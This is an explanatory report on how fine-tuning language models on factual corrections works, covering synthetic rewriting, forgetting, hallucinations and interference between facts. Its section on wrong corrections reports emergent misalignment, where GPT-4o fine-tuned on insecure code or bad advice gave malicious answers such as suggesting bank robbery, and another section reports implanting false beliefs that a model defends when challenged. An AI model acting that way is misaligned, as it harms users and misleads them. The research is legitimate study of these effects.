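The researchers then improved fine-tuning by having a language model write additional training text. It wrote rewordings and reversals of each training sentence, and conclusions that linked each document to the others. On several tests, the model fine-tuned on this larger set did better than the model with the original documents in its prompt. Adding the text even improved the fine-tuned model's answers to reworded questions about trained facts. All of the added text followed from the original documents, but it stated conclusions that the model would otherwise have had to draw for itself.

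Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and mostly used nonsense words, which may interfere with its reasoning. They cite evidence that other models show both behaviours separately, failing on reversals after fine-tuning but handling them when the facts are in the prompt. It seems safest to assume that a correction will not carry over to its consequences unless the training data states them.

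### Restating a fact in many forms

A developer with a few hundred corrections could write out the reversals and consequences by hand. For whole documents, researchers have used one language model to produce training text for another.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document and then write about how pairs and triplets of them are related. The document stays in the prompt to discourage GPT-4 from making things up. EntiGraph expanded the collection 350-fold, to 455 million tokens. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text, mixed with some general text, and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions.

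Training on the synthetic text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse than before. Yang and colleagues attribute this to heavy training on a narrow kind of text and to the lack of variety in how it presents each fact. Training on plain rephrasings helped less than the synthetic text, and adding more of them improved accuracy more slowly. Without this additional training, the model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages from the books, so the gain from the synthetic text was about 80% of the gain from lookup. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same ratio. Combining lookup with training on the synthetic text raised accuracy to 62.6%.

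The synthetic text also affected how often the model made things up. After instruction-tuning the models, the researchers asked them to summarize the books from memory, and then to do so in more detail. In the more detailed summaries, the model trained on the original text added mostly false claims. The EntiGraph model added relevant true claims and only slightly more false ones.

Yang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why rewriting can help even though it adds no information. They treat knowledge as links between things and assume that a language model memorises only the links that its training text states. Suppose one chapter of a book says that a woman works for a company, and another says that the company is in Oslo. Training on the book teaches both links but not the one between the woman and Oslo, which a synthetic passage about the two would state. As more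 passages are added, the share of known links grows, then levels off when it includes every pair that the original connects through some chain of links, so rewriting can't supply a fact that the source doesn't imply.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Active Reading, in which the model chooses how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or connecting a fact to related ones. It then applies each strategy and trains on the output. The researchers compared Active Reading with other ways of training Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each rewriting method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and on questions about information in company filings.

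| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42 | 3.93 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92 | 18.43 |
| Paraphrases | 25.74 | 43.87 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.87 | 44.23 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.25 | 61.49 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.85 | 84.71 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well without the document as the original model did with it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.55% with the documents. On the filings, having the document was still far better. Paraphrases stopped helping early, perhaps because there are only so many ways to reword a page. Questions and answers worked well at first and then levelled off, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words.

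Four billion words for 3,449 questions is more than a million words per question. The documents contain many other facts, so this overstates the amount of text needed for each one, but it is still far more than a single record. The gains also shrank as the researchers added documents. The model did substantially worse on the original questions when the training set had four or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles.

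Lin and colleagues got around this by making the training more like pretraining. They raised the learning rate 30-fold, which helped the model learn more facts but damaged skills it already had, and then mixed in a lot more general text to restore those skills. With this approach they rewrote all of Wikipedia, about 6 million articles, as 1 trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-weight model beat Llama 3.1 405B on factual questions. A trillion tokens is about a sixth of the tokens used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model, so the method is much better suited to building a more factual model than to repairing an existing one.

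### Holding up under pressure

Most of these experiments taught models things they didn't know, but a correction may also have to replace something the model already states with confidence. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well training can do that, although it trained falsehoods into a model instead of corrections.

They used 24 false claims, ranging from believable news, such as a golfer turning down a new league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write tens of thousands of documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 of that claim's documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

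One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model about it directly and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers left out responses that didn't clearly fit either. Except with the most absurd claims, the false version usually shaped the model's work on practical tasks, and it also carried over to the less direct questions.

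The fine-tuned model also tended to keep its false claims when challenged. When researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, its agreement with the claim fell only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the fine-tuned model often defended the claim with details from its training documents. A model that had only read the claim in its instructions abandoned it much more often. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

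These results look much better than those of Lampinen and colleagues, and the training documents probably explain much of the difference. The documents gave background, supporting arguments and possible consequences for the invented worlds, so the model may have read some of the conclusions it was tested on. Slocum and colleagues also found that training on varied documents generalized better to new situations than training on paraphrases of a single description.

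A true correction should be easier to implant than a false claim because it fits with what else the model has learned, although Slocum and colleagues did not test this. The method would work just as well for a mistaken correction. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

### After the next round of training

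Models usually go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and facts learned in one round can be lost in the next. Chen and colleagues took 2,000 short facts that Llama 3 8B didn't know and trained the model on them until it got them all right. They then trained it on a second dataset, which was either another collection of facts or a set of chats, code or mathematics problems, and asked about the first facts again. The table shows the percentage of the first facts that the model still got right.

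| First set of facts | After other facts (average) | After LAMA, the most damaging fact set on average | After chat, code or mathematics (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 4.3 | 57.9 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 7.7 | 58.4 |
| Random strings paired with each other | 13.5 | 2.1 | 38.9 |

Learning more facts did more damage on average than learning skills, but the damage varied widely by dataset and model. The model still answered 87.6% of the TriviaQA questions after training on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 9.4% after training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Across the same three fact sets, Mistral 7B kept 83.2% of its TriviaQA answers and Llama kept 37.8%. Both models are small and old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models.

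Many of the lost facts were probably still in the weights in some form. When Chen and colleagues mixed a tenth of the original facts into later training on chat, code and mathematics, accuracy on the original facts rose from 40.1% to 83.9%. The facts were unrelated, so training on a tenth of them couldn't have taught the model the rest. Mixing in a tenth helped less when the later training set also consisted of facts, and accuracy stayed below 60%.

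The researchers got better results by mixing random word sequences into the first round of training and general text into the second, with two filler examples for every real one. None of the filler contained the original facts. After learning other facts, the model kept an average of 88.9% of the TriviaQA answers and 53.2% of the random strings. According to the gradient formula, the filler should make the second round's updates less opposed to the first set of facts.

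However, the type of filler has to suit the round. When general text was added only in the first round, the TriviaQA figure fell to 8.8%, far below the figure with no filler. The full recipe also triples the amount of training data, and it did little to prevent forgetting caused by training on GSM8K. After that training, the model answered only 12.5% of the TriviaQA questions.

Chen and colleagues taught each fact as a short prompt and answer, much like an ordinary corrected example. A model may retain facts longer if it is trained on them in many forms, since Chang and colleagues found that gains from paraphrases fade more slowly than gains from identical copies. A developer who fine-tunes on a new batch of corrections every month comes close to the least favourable case in these experiments, in which one set of short facts follows another. Such a developer would be wise to retest earlier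 corrections after each batch.

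## Does training on corrections cause errors about other facts?

Training on corrections can make a model lose facts it learned in pretraining. How much it loses depends largely on whether the corrected facts were new to it and how long the training lasted. A model trained on wrong corrections in one field can also start to behave badly in others.

### Varying the share of new facts

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They took questions such as "Where was this person born?" from EntityQuestions, a dataset made from entries in the public database Wikidata. They sorted the questions by what PaLM 2-S knew, then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, with the share of Unknown examples ranging from none to all. Each set had the same mix of 12 question types.

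They fine-tuned the model on each set for 50 passes, tested it after every pass, and compared two points in training. The first, early stopping, is the pass with the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes. The second is the final pass, when the model had learned every answer in its training set.

No person, place or answer in the training sets appeared in the test questions, so fine-tuning could not teach the model the test answers. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it had almost certainly lost more of the base model's factual knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues count these losses as hallucinations, whether the fact is gone from the weights or the model fails to produce it.

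Test accuracy fell by up to 14 points as the share of Unknown examples rose, and the drop was larger with longer training. This alone doesn't show that Unknown examples do harm, because the training sets were all the same size, so those with more Unknown examples also had fewer Known ones.

To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the Unknown examples without replacing them and trained again. At early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt by that point. After 50 passes, the models trained on the full sets did clearly worse than the models trained on only the Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Training for 50 passes on Known examples alone did little damage.

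### Why the damage comes late

At early stopping, the model had learned most of the Known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The model learns Known examples quickly because it already gives the right answers some probability. It mostly has to learn to reply with a short answer in the expected form, and practice on one question helps with all the others. Each Unknown example requires the model to learn a separate association. Learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help the model place the next village, so it needs many passes through the examples to learn them all.

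Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results after each pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts that a model that has learned only the Known half will score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Learning the Unknown half too should lower the score by 4.15 points, to 36.4%. The actual scores were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted fall of 4.15 points is very close to the actual fall of 4.2.

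A formula like this only describes a correlation, and models learn more Unknown examples the longer they train. But the results from models trained for 50 passes on Known examples alone rule out training time as the main cause.

Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven types of question that the researchers had kept out of training, such as who founded an organisation or who wrote a book. The seven did not include types that were too similar to the training questions. In a formula fitted to these results, learning Unknown examples again lowered accuracy (−3.0) about as much as learning Known ones raised it (+3.2). Corrections about where villages are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

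### Which corrections help

The category of each correction also matters. In a second experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on 6,142 examples from one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of test questions it then answered correctly.

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
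|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best result. The gain came mostly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples. The model probably learns little from an answer it already gives with near certainty. A MaybeKnown example trains it to choose the right answer from several candidates, and that seems to carry over to other facts.

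The last row shows how much a model can forget when it is taught new facts this way. Between early stopping and the fiftieth pass, the model lost the correct answers to about 40% of the HighlyKnown test questions. The training portion of EntityQuestions has another 19,528 HighlyKnown questions of the same 12 types, and this model trained on none of them. If it lost those at the same rate, it forgot roughly 7,800 well-known answers while learning 6,142 new ones.

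The correction for Toledo District is therefore the helpful kind, and the one for Benedict is the harmful kind. A developer could filter out the Unknown examples, but Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers to identify them. Stopping training early takes less computation, but the model then learns few of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tested replacing the answers in the Unknown examples with "I don't know".

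### What later experiments confirmed

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and acknowledge that others might behave differently. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on these test facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable. The larger models followed the same pattern. Gekhman is an author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent check.

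The effect was smaller with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses that mention facts only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the best level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where the model started, because an early gain from learning how to answer offset much of the later loss.

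Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the overall share of new facts can be misleading. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. In some runs, they replaced all the training questions of one type with questions about people who were absent from the model's earlier training.

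When the birth-year questions in the training set were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three types of question fell by about three points or less. If the training set kept some known birth years, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown ones dominated. Even a small number of unknown birth years severely reduced accuracy when the set contained no known ones. Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions, and their main findings also held for other models, including Qwen3-8B.

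A correction file can easily contain a type of fact that is entirely new to the model. For example, a developer might notice that a model often misplaces small villages, and collect only the villages it got wrong. If the model had never learned where those villages are, every village location in the file will be new to it, even if these facts make up a small part of the whole training set.

This study also suggests that early stopping is less safe than it seemed. Dang and colleagues normally trained for three passes over the data, and they describe 20 passes as enough for the model to learn most of the new facts, so much of the damage came before the model had learned them. But replacing known facts with unknown ones also removes the benefit of training on known facts, and this design separates that loss from the harm done by unknown facts less cleanly than the filtering test by Gekhman and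 colleagues does.

The order of the examples matters too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and added known facts only at the end. When the known facts made up a fifth of the data, the model did better than one trained on the same examples in random order, and came close to a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% helped, and so did known facts of a different type from the unknown ones. A developer could do the same with little effort, since a model's HighlyKnown facts are easy to find.

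Training fewer weights with LoRA doesn't remove the problem. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts, then checked how many of 21,036 questions moved up or down a knowledge category. Losses exceeded gains in almost every setting. With ten new facts, the score for losses was 0.245 and the score for gains was 0.021. Adding ten facts the model already knew well ("HighlyKnown") for each new one lowered the loss score to 0.158 and raised the gain score to 0.068. Some of these shifts may be noise, because a question near the edge of a category can switch between rounds of sampling.

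The known facts also slowed learning. With 3,000 new facts and ten known facts for each new one, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten passes, compared with 98% without the known facts. Pletenev and colleagues also noticed that when certain answers were especially common in the training data, the model tended to give them to other questions. Training on a file that lists 50 villages in Hubbard County could therefore lead a model to put other villages there too.

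### New people and familiar ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the same problem by training a much smaller model, with 44 million weights, from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. They generated new wordings throughout training so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. They measured how well it predicted details such as a person's employer, and compared this with predictions based only on how common each employer was overall.

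As soon as the researchers' model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident false predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about these people than about those in the data, but still overconfident. During fine-tuning on new people, it therefore had to unlearn these false predictions as well as learn the right answers.

The model's performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, when it had still learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse with more new people. Zucchet and colleagues then mixed biographies of the original people back into the training data (replay). This reduced the final loss and helped the model recover some of what it had forgotten, but it did not prevent the initial collapse.

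In the experiments by Gekhman and by Kaplan, accuracy on old facts peaked first and fell only as the model learned new ones. One possible reason for the difference from this experiment is that those models also had to learn how to answer short questions, which may have raised accuracy and hidden some early damage. The model in this experiment had already been trained on biographies, so it had no such gain. It was also tiny and had been trained on nothing else, which may have made the facts it had learned easier to disrupt.

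Fine-tuning did no comparable damage when the people had already appeared in pretraining. In another run, the researchers pretrained a model on data about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest. The model got about half of the less common people's details right. Further training on those people raised this share to nearly 70% without a sudden loss elsewhere. This fits the results for MaybeKnown facts, since in both cases the training strengthened what the model had partly learned.

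All of these models are small by current standards, and the largest that Dang and colleagues tested has 32 billion weights. Kaplan and colleagues used only models without reasoning training. Corrections about well-documented facts may cause fewer errors about other facts in today's strongest models, since the results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that these models have usually stored well-documented facts already. But events after a model's training data ends are new to it, however large it is.

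### When the corrections are wrong

The corrections discussed so far have been true. If the model hasn't learned a fact, a false correction probably causes about as many errors about other facts as a true one, because the model has no stored answer for it to contradict. If the model has learned the right answer, a false correction trains it to contradict that answer, which can affect much more than the fact in question.

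In an extreme case from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer from one field, then gave it 44 test prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

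Models trained on any of the sets of wrong answers became misaligned, but those trained on correct answers did not. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm on average than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to catch them. The models trained on wrong advice were also more likely than the models trained on insecure code to give incorrect answers in a broader set of tests.

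To explain this, Wang and colleagues looked for features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature grew stronger in all the misaligned models. It was most active on text by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of whom give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen the model's imitation of such a character, because doing so makes the training answers more probable, and the model then adopts the character's other habits too.

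The share of wrong data needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers in a mix of correct and subtly wrong health advice were wrong, while code required three quarters. With 5% wrong data, the researchers saw no misaligned answers, although the toxic persona feature was already more active. They note that other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

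A correction file with an occasional wrong date is very different from the training data in these experiments, where the wrong answers were deliberate and often dangerous. The model would most likely just learn the wrong date. A systematic fault would be more serious, for example if an unreliable model wrote all the corrections on medicine.

The format of the training data may also matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to persona features and found many stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Fine-tuning four open models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same material did. Because the material was about villainy rather than factual errors, this result only suggests that wrong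 corrections might be riskier to train on as questions and answers than as ordinary documents.

### Reversing the effect of wrong answers

A small amount of correct data can reverse most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous response. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

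The reversal was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Correct answers from another field seem to remove the general bad behaviour more easily than the specific habit that caused it.

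Individual false facts would probably be even harder to undo than the changes in conduct that Wang and colleagues measured. A few hundred good answers on any subject can change a model's general conduct, but they are unlikely to teach it the right answers to 6,000 separate questions, because learning one isolated fact does little to help it learn the next. A developer who finds a faulty batch of corrections could fix those records and fine-tune again from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that batch.

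## Why does learning new facts disturb old ones?

A model that learns the locations of a few thousand unfamiliar villages may afterwards put Milan in the wrong country. Researchers have three main explanations for this, which differ on which old facts the model is likely to get wrong.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Fine-tuning may teach the model to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the answers, because it gives the model an answer to imitate for every question, including questions about things that were not in its earlier training data. Kaplan and colleagues credit this idea to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher John Schulman. Another possibility is that the weights have no room left, so new facts replace old ones. A third is that new facts interfere with the stored facts most similar to them.

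| Explanation | Old facts that should suffer | Expected damage if the new names resemble nothing the model has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | All kinds, whenever the training set contains unknown facts | About the same |
| Full storage | All kinds, and more of them as the number of new facts grows | About the same |
| Overlap | Facts about things similar to the new ones | Very little |

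More than one of these explanations could be true. The last column is the most useful because a researcher can invent names of either kind and compare the results.

### Is there room for more facts?

In a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store. They trained models from scratch on up to 20 million invented people and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to hold what each model had learned. For N facts of a single type, such as the country each place is in, a simplified version of their formula is

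bits ≈ N log₂(N₀/N) + N log₂ D

N₀ is the number of possible names and D is the number of possible answers. The first term is the number of bits needed to record which names exist, and the second is the number needed to record the answer for each name.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure held for models of different sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much can language models memorize?* uses a different method and estimates about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

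Given these figures, running out of storage is unlikely to be the cause of the damage in small fine-tuning runs. For example, a run might teach a model 8,000 new places, with names drawn from about 4 billion possibilities and answers from about 200 countries. The formula gives roughly 27 bits per fact, or a little over 200,000 bits in total. A model with 1.5 billion weights can hold about 3 billion bits.

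Real models probably hold far fewer useful facts than that. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each token of useful text with seven tokens of junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. A twentieth of 3 billion bits is still 150 million bits, and the new facts would take up less than 0.2% of that. Yet in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, a model of this size lost about 15 points of accuracy on well-known facts while learning 8,000 new ones.

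Storage may still limit what a model learns in pretraining. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights, even with 100 passes over the data.

### Learning how to guess

The guessing explanation has better experimental support. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that a model finds unfamiliar examples hard to learn one by one. It can still lower its loss on them by learning what their answers tend to look like. The best such "blind guess" is the single distribution of answers, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

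P(guess) = the P that minimises Σ loss(P, target answer), summed over unfamiliar examples

In SFT, this guess matches how often each answer occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it for any unfamiliar question.

They tested the idea with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In another, the familiar questions still had all four letters as answers, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. A model that knows nothing about a question and gives each letter a probability of a quarter has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If it learns to give B and C a probability of a half each on unfamiliar questions, its loss on them halves to log 2, or about 0.69,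 even though it has learned none of the facts being tested.

Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards a quarter for each letter, and the second model's moved towards half for B and half for C. Their training data differed only in the answers to unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how each model guessed.

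The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer. A model trained on the true answers to all questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples, gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned regardless of which questions were unfamiliar. It declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the number of "I don't know" targets does not explain the second model's behavior.

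Reinforcement learning produced similar results. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct MMLU answer and −3 for a wrong one, and let it abstain. A random guess among four options then scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining scored −3, guessing was better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on them.

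So a correction file teaches more than the facts in it. The record for Benedict also trains the model to name a county when asked about an obscure village, and the model may learn this long before it learns which county is correct. But Kang and colleagues tested how a model answers questions it could not answer before fine-tuning, so their experiments do not explain why it would lose an answer it used to give reliably.

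### Invented towns and random identifiers

To find out why models lose such answers, Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer which country an invented place was in. The correct answers were real countries chosen at random. In half of the datasets, the places had plausible names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other datasets, they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The datasets ranged from 1,000 to a million facts.

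The model learned all the new facts in every case and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But its accuracy on held-out facts depended heavily on the kind of name used in the new facts. After it learned a million facts about plausible names, that accuracy was 39 points below its peak, while with random identifiers the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every dataset size.

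A million identifiers did less damage than a million names, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply ran out of room. It is also evidence against the simple form of the guessing explanation, since the model had equally little information about both kinds of place and had to produce an answer for all of them.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a plausible name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal vectors for each kind of name and its vectors for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers then trained a model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

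| New names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Plausible names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Plausible names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

New facts did more damage the more they resembled old ones, but the form of the answers made almost no difference. In a test with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues paired plausible place names and identifiers with real countries, invented countries and random country labels. The model lost 38 to 41 points with plausible place names, whatever the answer was, and 4 points with identifiers.

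They also tracked how far the model's internal vectors for held-out places moved during training. In the first pass over the data, the vectors drifted by about 5% in every condition, which they attributed to the model learning the question format. After that, the drift stopped with identifiers but rose to about 11% with plausible names.

### A memory whose entries overlap

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of storage, an associative memory. In it, the language model turns each subject x, such as Milan, into a vector k(x), called its key. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix W with one term for every stored fact:

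W = Σ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ

To look up a fact, the model multiplies W by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer vector. This gives every answer a score:

s(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x)

A model stores facts about far more things than its vectors have dimensions, so its keys cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they were, only the term for Milan would contribute when the model looked up Milan. Instead, every lookup also picks up a little of what the model stored under other keys, and more from similar keys.

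Now the model trains on a new fact. As before, the gradient for each score is the answer's probability minus its target, and a step moves the score the other way. If the step changes only W, the change is

ΔW = η (u(new answer) − ū) k(new subject)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The update has the same form as an entry in the memory. To see what it does to an old fact, multiply it by the old subject's key and compare the result with each answer vector again:

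change in s(y, old subject) = η × [u(y) · (u(new answer) − ū)] × [k(new subject) · k(old subject)]

The first bracket depends only on the answers and is the same for every old subject. The second bracket is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how strongly the update affects a particular old fact.

As an invented example, suppose the model has to learn that Bergadena is in Greece, and currently gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1. Let η be 1, and let the answer vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The first bracket is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Greece, −0.6 for Italy and −0.3 for Spain. The memory already holds two facts with the answer Italy, which are the country Milan is in and the country the opera *La traviata* comes from. Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's and 0.1 with the opera's.

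| Stored fact | Overlap | Italy's score, before → after | Greece's score, before → after | Answer after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan → Italy | 0.8 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 1.00 → 1.72 | Greece |
| *La traviata* → Italy | 0.1 | 2.00 → 1.94 | 1.00 → 1.09 | Italy |

The same update makes the model forget where Milan is and hardly touches the opera. A real step is much smaller, but fine-tuning takes many of them. New facts with different answers push an old fact's scores in different directions, so the pushes partly cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of the summed squares of the overlaps. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

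Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m is the old answer's lead over its closest rival, S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all new subjects, and d is the number of dimensions. In the example, it would take 64 new subjects with an overlap of 0.1 to match the effect of one with an overlap of 0.8.

This account fits several results. Once the model has learned a new fact, ū is almost equal to the new answer's vector and the updates fade, which would explain why forgetting levels off. Facts with a smaller lead should also be easier to lose. This matches the experiment with 8,000 new facts, where accuracy fell by about 21 points on held-out MaybeKnown questions and by about 13 points, measured from before fine-tuning, on HighlyKnown ones.

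The formula does badly with the measured similarities, though. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a value of S at least 20 times as large as 10,000 plausible names could. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more damage, but they lowered the model's score by at most 4 points, while the names lowered it by 10.3. Part of the measured similarity may be common to all the model's vectors and have no effect on forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues call the theory qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions are worse than others.

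The theory also makes strong assumptions. The derivation keeps the keys fixed, but the vectors in the real model drifted. It also requires every new fact to have a different answer, but the experiments used the same countries repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge both simplifications. The graded experiment is better evidence for overlap than the theory is.

### Two ways to limit the damage

If forgetting comes from updates that spill over into other answers, a penalty on changes to the model's answers should reduce it. Self-distillation adds such a penalty. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together with the loss

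loss = loss on the target answers + λ × τ² × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

averaged over the tokens in the batch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and was 1. τ is a temperature that divides the scores before the software turns them into probabilities. They set it to 0.5, which makes likely answers count for more.

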